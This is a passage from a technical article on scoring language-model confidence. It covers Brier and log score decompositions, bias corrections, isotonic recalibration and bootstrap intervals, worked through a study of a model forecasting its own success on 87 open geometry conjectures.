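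The log score's infinite penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence falls entirely in the miscalibration term, because $D(\bar y_k\|c_k)$ is infinite if $c_k=1$ and even one answer in the group is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave 100 to wrong answers in Dai and Wang's tests, so its log score would be infinite. Its average Brier penalty on replies of 100 is only 0.21. An evaluator can keep the log score finite by capping confidence, but the result then depends on the cap. The penalty for a wrong answer at the cap is 4.6 if the cap is 0.99 and 6.9 if it is 0.999.

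### Forecasts on 87 open conjectures

A recent experiment is clear enough to work through by hand. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to forecast its own success on open problems in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99.

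Until September 1, the same model family worked on all 100. It could search the literature, run symbolic and numerical calculations, keep files and use parallel copies of itself as researchers and reviewers. A separate copy checked each claimed solution. The researchers also had every solution formalized in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step of a proof, and used two other models to check that the formal statement matched the original conjecture.

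The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two by the model while it was making the list and six in published work. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. The other two were written without a necessary condition, and the model's answers relied on that omission, so they were correct but didn't settle the intended conjecture. In one, setting a parameter to zero made the equation hold automatically.

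Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved nine, or 10.3% (95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%). Its mean forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The Brier score was 0.351, ECE was 0.513 and AUROC was 0.714. The exclusions barely change the results. With all 100 problems included, 13 of them solved, the Brier score is 0.346 and AUROC is 0.709.

Khaitan and colleagues report results in five confidence bands. The last two columns of this table come from applying the formula above to these results, with each band's mean forecast as $c_k$.

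| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Mean forecast | Share solved | Adds to miscalibration | Adds to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.1100 | 0.0015 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.0706 | 0.0006 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.0586 | 0.0010 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.0186 | 0.0068 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.0093 | 0.0001 |
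| All | 87 | 9 | 0.617 | 0.103 | 0.2671 | 0.0100 |

For example, the first band adds (42/87) × (0.525 − 0.048)² = 0.110 to miscalibration. Outcome uncertainty is 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093. The total is 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350, which differs from the reported 0.351 because of variation within the bands and rounding.

About three quarters of the Brier score is therefore miscalibration, which rescaling could in principle remove. The next table lists scores for alternative forecasts on the same problems. The log scores also come from the band averages.

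| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.350 | 0.915 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Always 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.333 |
| Each band's own share solved | 0.083 | 0.289 |

The last row is somewhat optimistic because the new values were set and scored on the same outcomes, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. A constant forecast of 0.103 removes most of the loss, even though it discards the ranking. Even a constant 0.185, the top of the interval for the success rate, would have scored 0.099.

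The score left after recalibration can still include loss from a fault in the confidence signal. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of item, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 is *grouping loss*, the part of the score that comes from giving the same confidence to items whose true chances differ. The other 0.09 would remain even if the forecaster knew each item's type. Recalibration can't reduce either part, but a better confidence signal could reduce the grouping loss. For the conjectures, the remaining 0.083 combines the two parts in unknown proportions, because nobody knows each problem's true chance of being solved.

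### Limits of the conjecture study

The model chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 0.50 or more. This selection narrows the range of forecasts, which probably lowers discrimination, and leaves forecasts below 0.50 untested. It doesn't by itself explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster would be right on about 60% of the problems it rated 0.6 even if it discarded those it rated below 0.50.

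It is also unclear exactly what event the model was forecasting. Khaitan and colleagues don't specify the prompts, the number of attempts or the computing effort for each problem, so the effort may not match the "one or two focused sessions" in the original request. If problems with high forecasts received more effort, that could have produced some of the ranking. The paper also doesn't establish that every problem got the same literature search to rule out rediscovery of known results.

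The nine successes are not independent either, because five of them came from two lines of work. One compactness argument settled two related problems, and one analysis of normal forms settled three more. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole groups of related problems from the 92 that were open when the forecasts were made. The 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the model can rank conjectures.

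The study covers one model and one branch of mathematics. In several of the harder proofs, the Lean version assumes some geometric facts because Lean's mathematics library doesn't yet contain them. This limits what the formal certificates cover, but dozens of problems would have to be misgraded for a mean forecast of 0.617 to look calibrated.

### How an AUROC of 0.714 fits with discrimination of 0.010

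Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs. The solved problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of them, counting ties as half, which is an AUROC of about 0.71. The band table alone gives 0.723. An AUROC this far above 0.5 can look inconsistent with a discrimination term of only 0.010.

Discrimination is low partly because the success rate is low. It can't exceed outcome uncertainty, so it could have been at most 0.093. Most of the problems, 61 of 87, are in the two lowest bands, where the model solved about 5%. That is only 5 percentage points from the overall rate, and discrimination averages the squared differences, so these problems add little (0.05 squared is 0.0025). The eight problems in the 0.80–0.89 band account for two thirds of the discrimination.

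A formula makes the role of the success rate explicit. Let $f_k$ be the share of correct answers that get confidence $c_k$, and $g_k$ the share of wrong answers that get it. Then $w_k=\bar y f_k+(1-\bar y)g_k$ and $\bar y_k=\bar y f_k/w_k$, so

$$\bar y_k-\bar y=\frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)(f_k-g_k)}{w_k}$$

and

$$\text{discrimination}=\bar y^2(1-\bar y)^2\sum_k\frac{(f_k-g_k)^2}{w_k}.$$

AUROC depends on $f_k$, $g_k$ and the order of the confidence values, but not on $\bar y$. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* makes the same point about credit scores, where AUROC depends on how scores are distributed among defaulters and non-defaulters but not on how common default is. If the model had solved half the conjectures, and forecasts for solved and unsolved problems were distributed as before within each group, AUROC would be unchanged but discrimination would rise from 0.010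 to 0.050.

AUROC also does not depend on the size of the forecasts. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing remapping of the forecasts leaves AUROC unchanged. For example, dividing all 87 forecasts by six would reduce the Brier score from 0.350 to about 0.090 but leave AUROC at 0.714.

AUROC and discrimination can rank two confidence signals differently, even on the same answers. Suppose a model gets 50 answers right and 50 wrong. One signal gives low confidence to 25 of the wrong answers and high confidence to everything else. Another gives high confidence to three quarters of the right answers and one quarter of the wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but discrimination is 0.083 for the first signal and 0.063 for the second. The first is higher because its low-confidence group is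 entirely wrong, and discrimination squares the gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. A slightly weaker version of the first signal would have a lower AUROC than the second but still higher discrimination.

Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, trace a similar disagreement to the weights implicit in the Gini score, a ranking measure closely related to AUROC. Those weights depend on the predictions being scored, so comparing predictors by Gini score effectively holds them to different standards. They recommend Murphy's discrimination term for choosing between predictors. That seems right when the probabilities themselves will be used, though AUROC remains useful for comparing rankings across test sets with different success rates. In practice, AUROC and the discrimination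 term often agree. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) found a strong association between them in one set of forecasts, and only a weak one between AUROC and the total Brier score.

### Comparing models by Brier score or ECE

A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because good discrimination can outweigh miscalibration. Suppose a third forecaster for the ten answers, seven right and three wrong, reports 0.95 on each right answer and 0.40 on each wrong one. Its Brier score is 0.050, far better than the 0.210 from always reporting 0.7. But its ECE is 0.155, while the constant forecaster's is zero.

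Comparisons across datasets are even less reliable, as with Yates's two diagnosticians, and perfect predictions on one dataset can score worse than biased predictions on another. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated medical predictions with known true risks. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for everyone had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking had a median of 0.168. Osteoporosis was easier to predict with small squared error because about 7% of the people in the underlying data had it, while 26% smoked.

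ECE has the opposite weakness, because it contains no discrimination term. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that anyone could exploit this by copying the constant forecaster and giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. This would lower ECE without changing accuracy, so a paper that reported only those two metrics would show an improvement.

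Less artificial methods can do similar damage. Resin re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that an earlier study had ranked best using calibration error alone. The method sorts each class's probabilities into bins and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. Averaged over seven classifiers on a ten-class dataset, it reduced miscalibration from 0.00063 to 0.00009. But the binning gave many different predictions the same value, and discrimination fell from 0.083 to 0.072. The Brier score worsened from 0.0078 to 0.0183, and the classifiers' error rate rose from 4.9% to 11.0%.

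ECE also did not reflect the difference in discrimination between the language-model signals in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The researchers had predicted that sampling agreement would have the best ECE and verbalized confidence the worst, but the values were too close to rank.

Reporting all three parts solves these problems for signals scored on the same answers, but not for comparisons between models of different accuracy. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that outcome uncertainty is identical for all models on a fixed test set, which is true in its experiment because every model forecasts the same outcomes. When models rate their own answers, the outcome is whether each model was right, so outcome uncertainty can differ between models even on the same questions. *From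 Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore treats it as comparable only within one combination of model and dataset.

For example, suppose Model A is right on 90% of questions and always reports 0.9. Its Brier score is 0.09, which is entirely outcome uncertainty. Model B is right on 60% of the same questions, is perfectly calibrated and has discrimination of 0.10, so it scores 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Model A has the better Brier score, but only Model B's confidence helps find errors.

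Dividing discrimination by outcome uncertainty, which is its maximum, makes the comparison fairer. The result is 0% for Model A and 42% for Model B. The *Brier skill score* applies the same idea to the total score. It is one minus the ratio of the Brier score to outcome uncertainty, so it is zero when every forecast equals the overall accuracy. For the conjecture forecasts, it is −2.8.

The division doesn't remove all dependence on accuracy. Discrimination in the conjecture study is 11% of its maximum, but it would be 20% if the model had solved half the problems with the same $f_k$ and $g_k$. Equal accuracy doesn't make scores comparable either, because the chances of success may be near 0 and 1 on one set of questions and near 0.5 on another. Hoessly simulated two populations in which the event happened half the time. Noisy predictions in the population with more widely spread risks had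 a median Brier score of 0.179, better than the 0.200 for perfect predictions in the other.

### The Yates decomposition

Yates's 1982 review also introduced a decomposition that needs no confidence groups. The mean of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Applying this to $c-y$ gives

$$\mathrm{BS}=\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(c)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,y)+(\bar c-\bar y)^2,$$

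where $\bar c$ is mean confidence. The first term is outcome uncertainty again. The last is squared overall bias, which is zero when mean confidence equals accuracy.

For the conjecture study, the band averages give 0.093 + 0.011 − 0.018 + 0.263, which sums to 0.350 before rounding. Overall bias accounts for 0.263 of this, nearly as much as Murphy's miscalibration term of 0.267. The forecasts were therefore too high by a similar amount in most bands, which explains why a crude correction such as dividing by six works so well.

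The covariance equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ times the difference between mean confidence in right answers and mean confidence in wrong ones. The model's forecasts averaged 0.70 for the conjectures it solved and 0.61 for those it didn't. Unlike Murphy's discrimination term, the covariance can be negative, as it would be if the model had been more confident about the problems it failed to solve. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes Yates's components as easier to understand than Murphy's, and splits the variance of the forecasts in two. One part is the least variance that would produce the observed difference in means, about 0.001 here. The other 0.010 is scatter among problems with the same outcome.

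The variance term is harder to interpret. Lower variance improves the score if everything else stays the same, but a forecaster can reach zero variance only by always giving the same number, which also makes the covariance zero. Yates recognized this and advised forecasters to minimize variance only as far as their ability to tell events apart allowed. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites the formula as three terms that can't be negative:

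$$\mathrm{BS}=(\sigma_c-\sigma_y)^2+2\bigl(\sigma_c\sigma_y-\mathrm{Cov}(c,y)\bigr)+(\bar c-\bar y)^2,$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of confidence and correctness. All three terms are zero only with perfect foresight, so a positive first term isn't necessarily a calibration fault. The forecaster who always reports 0.7 is calibrated, but its first term is 0.210.

The Yates bias term can also miss miscalibration that averages out. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on half its answers and 0.5 on the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the bias term is zero. Murphy's miscalibration term is 0.04. In the Yates formula, the same loss appears as a confidence variance of 0.04, with zero covariance to offset it.

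## Estimating the parts from a finite test set

Miscalibration and discrimination both depend on a model's true accuracy at each confidence level. A test set gives only an estimate of that accuracy, and the estimate depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. Wide groups average over differences in confidence, but narrowing them leaves so few answers in each group that chance has a large effect on the measured accuracy.

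### The residual when confidence varies within a bin

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive the gap between the Brier score and the sum of its three parts when a bin contains different confidences. With $\bar c_k$ as the mean confidence in bin $k$, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(c_i-\bar c_k)^2-\frac2n\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(c_i-\bar c_k)(y_i-\bar y_k).$$

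Giving each distinct stated confidence its own bin makes the decomposition exact, because the variance and covariance terms are both zero when every answer in a bin has the same confidence.

The forecasts on open conjectures show how much the grouping matters. Khaitan and colleagues list every forecast, and their band averages show which forecasts belonged to the excluded problems. The remaining 87 problems have only ten distinct forecast values: 0.52 and the multiples of 0.05 from 0.50 to 0.90. Outcome uncertainty is 0.0927 in every row below. Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

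| Grouping | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Sum of the three parts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.2636 | 0 | 0.3564 | −0.0054 |
| Four bands (top two merged) | 0.2651 | 0.0086 | 0.3493 | 0.0016 |
| Five bands | 0.2672 | 0.0100 | 0.3499 | 0.0010 |
| Ten distinct values | 0.2706 | 0.0124 | 0.3510 | 0 |

The residual is small here but can be much larger. Stephenson and colleagues analysed 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature with a Brier score of 0.19. With very few bins, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the score, because the bins discarded useful differences between forecasts.

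The table also shows a drawback of exact grouping, which is that miscalibration and discrimination both rise as the groups get smaller. Token-level confidence is the extreme case, since nearly every answer has its own value. With one answer per group, each group's accuracy is 0 or 1, so miscalibration equals the entire Brier score, discrimination is at its maximum, and the decomposition is useless even though it is exact.

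### Why estimated miscalibration is too high

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$. The group's observed accuracy $\bar y_k$ still varies by chance around $c_k$, with variance $c_k(1-c_k)/n_k$. The expected squared gap is therefore

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(c_k-\bar y_k)^2\bigr]=\frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{n_k}.$$

The decomposition weights this by $n_k/n$, which cancels the group size. Adding up $K$ groups gives

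$$\mathbb E[\text{estimated miscalibration}]=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k(1-c_k).$$

With 200 answers, ten groups and $c_k=0.5$ throughout, the expected value is 10 × 0.25/200 = 0.0125. Its square root is 0.112, so the perfectly calibrated model appears to have a typical gap of 11 percentage points. This is the worst case for ten groups, because $c(1-c)$ is largest at 0.5. If confidence is spread evenly over 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the expected value is 0.0084, or a typical gap of 9 points.

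A miscalibrated model has the same bias on top of its real miscalibration, with $c_k$ now standing for each group's true accuracy. Discrimination is usually too high as well, because chance differences between groups look like real ones. If $\mu$ is the true overall accuracy, the expected excess is

$$\frac1n\Bigl[\sum_k c_k(1-c_k)-\mu(1-\mu)\Bigr].$$

This can be negative when nearly every group is either all right or all wrong.

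ECE has a related bias. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces it to the absolute value, which makes chance errors above and below the true accuracy add up instead of cancelling. In one of the paper's examples, the true gap at a point on the calibration curve is 0.010, but the expected absolute gap is 0.025. For the calibrated model with 200 answers in ten equal groups, ECE averages about 0.09. The bias is greater in smaller samples, so a minority subgroup can look worse calibrated than the majority even when the two are equally well calibrated.

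Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose shrinking the whole curve of estimated gaps by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus chance error would produce the observed average. This method removed the most bias in their simulations, though it could slightly increase the average error when there was little bias to remove.

### The Ferro–Fricker correction

For the Brier score, an evaluator can estimate the bias from the data and subtract it. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, adjust all three parts. Define

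$$v_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k),\qquad u=\frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n-1}.$$

The corrected parts are

$$\text{miscalibration}-\frac1n\sum_k v_k,$$
$$\text{discrimination}-\frac1n\sum_k v_k+u,$$
$$\text{outcome uncertainty}+u.$$

The adjustments cancel, so the total doesn't change. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition is completely unbiased, but theirs has smaller biases than the standard one. Their decomposition needs at least two answers in every group, because $v_k$ is 0/0 for a single answer.

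The top band in the conjecture data contains one problem, so it has to be merged with the band below.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | $v_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.0465 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.0526 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.1544 |
| 0.80–0.99 | 9 | 3 | 0.2500 |

The last column adds up to 0.5035, and dividing by 87 gives 0.0058. The other adjustment is $u$ = 0.0927/86 = 0.0011. The corrected parts are therefore:

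- miscalibration: 0.2651 − 0.0058 = 0.2594 (from unrounded values)
- discrimination: 0.0086 − 0.0058 + 0.0011 = 0.0039
- outcome uncertainty: 0.0927 + 0.0011 = 0.0938

Miscalibration barely changes, but discrimination falls by more than half. Even the remaining 0.004 depends on the grouping. If we start from the ten distinct values and merge only the two that occur once (0.52 with 0.50, and 0.90 with 0.85), the eight resulting groups have an uncorrected discrimination of 0.0101 and a corrected value of −0.0010. True discrimination can't be negative, so the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero, which is not surprising with only nine solved problems.

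### Isotonic regression and the CORP estimator

*Isotonic regression* chooses the groups from the data. It finds the recalibrated values with the lowest squared error among those that never fall as confidence rises. The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm computes them by going through the answers in order of confidence and averaging neighbouring values whenever one is lower than the one before it.

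| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The third answer's 0 is lower than the second's 1, so the algorithm replaces both with 1/2. The fourth answer's 0 is now lower than 1/2, so all three become 1/3. The values then never decrease from one answer to the next, so the algorithm stops.

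The Brier score is 0.259 for the stated confidences, 0.111 for the fitted values, and 0.250 for a constant confidence of 0.5, the overall accuracy. Miscalibration is therefore 0.259 − 0.111 = 0.148, and discrimination is 0.250 − 0.111 = 0.139.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) call this approach CORP in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. CORP keeps the decomposition exact, with no negative parts, and doesn't require choosing bins. In their motivating example, a set of 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, changing from nine bins to ten or eleven drastically altered the reliability diagram.

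For the conjectures, the algorithm produces five groups of forecasts, with success rates of 4.8% for forecasts of 0.50–0.55, 5.3% for 0.60–0.65, 17.6% for 0.70–0.75, 25% for 0.80 and 40% for 0.85–0.90. The parts combine as 0.267 − 0.009 + 0.093 = 0.351, with no residual.

CORP assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. When accuracy does fall, CORP counts the reversed ordering as miscalibration. The forecaster who reports 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one therefore has zero discrimination under CORP, instead of the maximum. Evaluators should also check accuracy at each common confidence value, because the smoothed curve would hide a fault such as lower accuracy at 100 than at 95.

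The method can also overfit. If the six outcomes above were coin flips, the true discrimination would be zero, but the estimate is more than half its maximum of 0.25. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the largest number of distinct values the method can fit to right-or-wrong data, which is 31 for 200 answers. It also cites a classical result that the expected number of distinct values grows only with the logarithm of $n$ when confidence carries no information.

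The same theory gives the bias in a simple case. Suppose a calibrated model's confidences are all different but very close to one value $c$. The expected miscalibration under CORP is

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

and the expected discrimination is the same without the leading 1. With 200 answers and $c=0.5$, estimated miscalibration averages 0.0073, compared with 0.0125 for ten fixed groups. At the conjecture study's success rate, 87 different but uninformative forecasts would have an average discrimination of 0.0043. The average would be somewhat lower with shared values, but chance alone could still account for a good part of the 0.009.

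Dimitriadis and colleagues found in simulations that CORP usually estimated the calibration curve more accurately than binning did, except when the true curve was nearly flat, where a very small number of bins did slightly better. This case matters for language models because their verbalized confidence often has little relation to accuracy.

### Bootstrap intervals and related items

A *bootstrap* estimates a score's uncertainty by recalculating the score on many random samples of answers from the test set. Each sample is drawn with replacement and is as large as the test set. A 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recalculated scores.

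Bootstrapping works well for the total Brier score but badly for miscalibration near zero, because resampling adds a second round of chance error. For the calibrated model with 200 answers in ten groups, the true value is 0, but the original estimate averages 0.0125 and the bootstrap estimates average about 0.024. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports intervals with the lopsided shape this would produce. For the signal from internal activations, the ECE of 0.037 is much closer to the bottom of its interval (0.031 to 0.058) than to the top.

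Simulating a calibrated model is a better test. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences, marks each answer correct at random with probability equal to its confidence, and recalculates miscalibration. Repeating this shows how much miscalibration chance alone would produce. Khaitan and colleagues did a similar calculation for the number of solved conjectures. If the forecasts were accurate and the outcomes independent, the probability of nine or fewer solutions would be about 10⁻²⁴. To test discrimination, the evaluator can instead shuffle the outcomes among the answers.

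All of these methods need adjusting when answers are related. For one analysis, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* collected 13,056 probabilities from each model by showing it 768 biological hypotheses, each with 17 different amounts of evidence. Its bootstrap resamples whole hypotheses, keeping all 17 forecasts for each one together, because forecasts about the same hypothesis are not independent.

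The same applies to repeated samples. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses 1,000 questions per benchmark and ten answers to each. If the correctness of any two answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.6, the 10,000 answers give about as much information about overall accuracy as 10,000/(1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1,560 independent ones. The Ferro–Fricker correction would also be too small, because it assumes independent answers. Resampling by question fixes the interval. If the ten answers share one confidence value, averaging their outcomes before applying the correction fixes the correction. When questions share a source document or a method of solution, the evaluator should resample them as a group, as Khaitan and colleagues did for AUROC.

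### Held-out recalibration

Recalibration looks better than it is when the recalibrated values are fitted and scored on the same answers. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes the standard decomposition as too optimistic for this reason. The evaluator can instead use *cross-fitting*, which means dividing the answers into, say, five groups, fitting the recalibration on four and applying it to the fifth, then rotating until every answer has a recalibrated value from a fit that excluded it. The three parts of the decomposition are still differences between average scores, the form Siegert uses, so they add up exactly. Discrimination can now be negative, which means the recalibrated values scored worse than the overall accuracy.

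For the conjectures, the smallest possible held-out part is one problem, predicted from the others in its band.

| Forecast | Scored on the same problems | Leaving one out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 0.0927 | 0.0949 |
| Success rate of each of the four bands | 0.0842 | 0.0963 |

The bands appear to improve on the overall rate by 0.0086 in the first column but are worse by 0.0013 in the second. Leaving one problem out is somewhat pessimistic, because noise in the fitted rates increases the error. The Ferro–Fricker estimate for the four bands, 0.0900, lies between the two figures. Problems related to the omitted one remain in the fit, so a stricter test would leave out whole families.

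Cross-fitting can make estimates less accurate in small samples. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests methods that combine a few labelled items with many model scores to estimate an average. With 20 labels, intervals based on isotonic recalibration contained the true average 81% to 87% of the time. Leave-one-out cross-fitting raised this to between 90.5% and 92.5%, but it also widened the intervals and increased the errors in the estimates.

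### Recommended procedure and sample sizes

1. Group verbalized confidence by its exact stated values, and merge values with fewer than about ten answers with a neighbour. For token-level confidence, use CORP.
2. Report the parts before and after the Ferro–Fricker correction, with the number of groups and the number of right and wrong answers.
3. Compare miscalibration with simulated calibrated outcomes, and discrimination with shuffled outcomes.
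4. Calculate intervals by resampling questions, or families of related questions.
5. With a few hundred answers or more, cross-fit the recalibration and keep related questions in the same part.

The next table shows how large the chance effects are when accuracy is 50% and answers are independent. The middle columns give the average result for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.5. The last column gives the discrimination that uninformative confidence would exceed only 5% of the time. Except for the CORP column, the figures assume ten equal-sized groups.

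| Answers | Miscalibration | Miscalibration (CORP) | ECE | Discrimination needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

One or two hundred answers are enough to find severe overconfidence, because the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy can be estimated without grouping the answers. Its standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 answers. With ten groups, an estimated discrimination of 0.01 is significant at the 5% level with about 420 answers if accuracy is 50%, and with about 150 if it is 10%. However, a ranking of the same quality produces much less discrimination at 10% accuracy than at 50%, so detecting it takes more answers. ECE values such as 0.036 and 0.043 are hard to tell apart even with several thousand answers.

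Detecting small differences in the total Brier score also requires large samples. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an AI forecaster's true advantage of 0.02 over prediction-market prices. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

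## Tracing the score to individual items and groups

An average score doesn't show how much each answer contributed to it. An evaluator can split each answer's score into the same components as the average, but for a single answer, only the total loss can be interpreted.

### The loss on a single item

Let $p$ be an answer's stated confidence, $c$ its recalibrated confidence (the accuracy of its group), $b$ the overall accuracy and $y$ the outcome. Since each part of a proper score is a difference between average scores, it also has a value for one item. For the Brier score,

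$$\text{miscalibration}=(p-y)^2-(c-y)^2$$
$$\text{discrimination}=(b-y)^2-(c-y)^2$$
$$\text{outcome uncertainty}=(b-y)^2$$

Miscalibration minus discrimination plus outcome uncertainty equals $(p-y)^2$ for every item, and averaging over all items gives Murphy's three terms.

Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to each answer in a group, and 60% of the answers are right. Under the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.1² − 0.4² = −0.15 to miscalibration, and each wrong one contributes 0.9² − 0.6² = 0.45. The average is 0.6 × (−0.15) + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.09, which is the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.6. Under the log score, the two contributions are ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 and ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and their average, weighted the same way, is 0.31.

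The negative value for right answers looks odd, but it only means that lowering their confidence to 0.6 would have made their own scores worse. Expanding the squares separates the group's fault from the luck of the individual outcome:

$$(p-y)^2-(c-y)^2=(p-c)^2+2(p-c)(c-y).$$

The first term is 0.09 for every answer in the group. The second is −0.24 for a right answer and +0.36 for a wrong one, and it averages to zero across the group.

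An item's total loss depends only on its own confidence and outcome, but its miscalibration also depends on $c$, which comes from the other answers in the group. Miscalibration is therefore meaningful only as an average over a group. The evaluator must choose that group without looking at outcomes. In this example, averaging over only the wrong answers gives a miscalibration of 0.45, five times the true figure.

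### The worst forecasts on open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues list every forecast and solution in their study of open conjectures. The table below ranks some of the 87 problems by loss and uses $c$ from the isotonic fit. Outcome uncertainty is 0.011 for each unsolved problem and 0.804 for each solved one.

| Problem | Forecast | Solved | Brier loss | Log loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
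|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact index of the Carlotto–Schulz hypertorus | 0.90 | No | 0.810 | 2.303 | 0.650 | −0.149 |
| Critical hyperbolic catenoid has index four | 0.85 | No | 0.723 | 1.897 | 0.563 | −0.149 |
| Pentagonal Faber–Krahn | 0.85 | No | 0.723 | 1.897 | 0.563 | −0.149 |
| Three problems, each | 0.80 | No | 0.640 | 1.609 | 0.578 | −0.052 |
| Seven problems, each | 0.75 | No | 0.563 | 1.386 | 0.531 | −0.020 |
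| Round-sphere p-width plateau | 0.50 | Yes | 0.250 | 0.693 | −0.657 | −0.103 |
| Finitely many infinite Steklov lengths | 0.75 | Yes | 0.063 | 0.288 | −0.616 | 0.126 |
| All-order W-congruence identity | 0.85 | Yes | 0.023 | 0.163 | −0.338 | 0.444 |
| Positive hyperbolic exterior Robin threshold | 0.85 | Yes | 0.023 | 0.163 | −0.338 | 0.444 |

An item's miscalibration depends on its group, but its total loss does not. The hypertorus problem has a total loss of 0.810. Its miscalibration is 0.650 because the isotonic fit pools it with the four problems that had forecasts of 0.85, two of which were successes. If it formed its own group, its recalibrated confidence would be 0 and its miscalibration would be 0.810.

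The Brier and log scores rank the items in the same order, because both losses increase with the distance between forecast and outcome. They differ only in how heavily they weight extreme errors, and these forecasts are not extreme enough for that to matter much. The six unsolved problems with forecasts of 0.80 or more account for 13.7% of the total loss under both scores. If the model had given the hypertorus problem 0.99 instead of 0.90, its share of the total loss would have risen from 2.7% to 3.2% under the Brier score, but from 2.9% to 5.6% under the log score.

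A few very overconfident forecasts explain only part of the bad score. Deleting all 13 unsolved problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more would lower the Brier score only from 0.351 to 0.303, which is still worse than always forecasting 0.5. Those 13 problems contribute 27% of the total, less than the 36% from the 40 unsolved problems with forecasts from 0.50 to 0.55.

### Removing two families of linked problems

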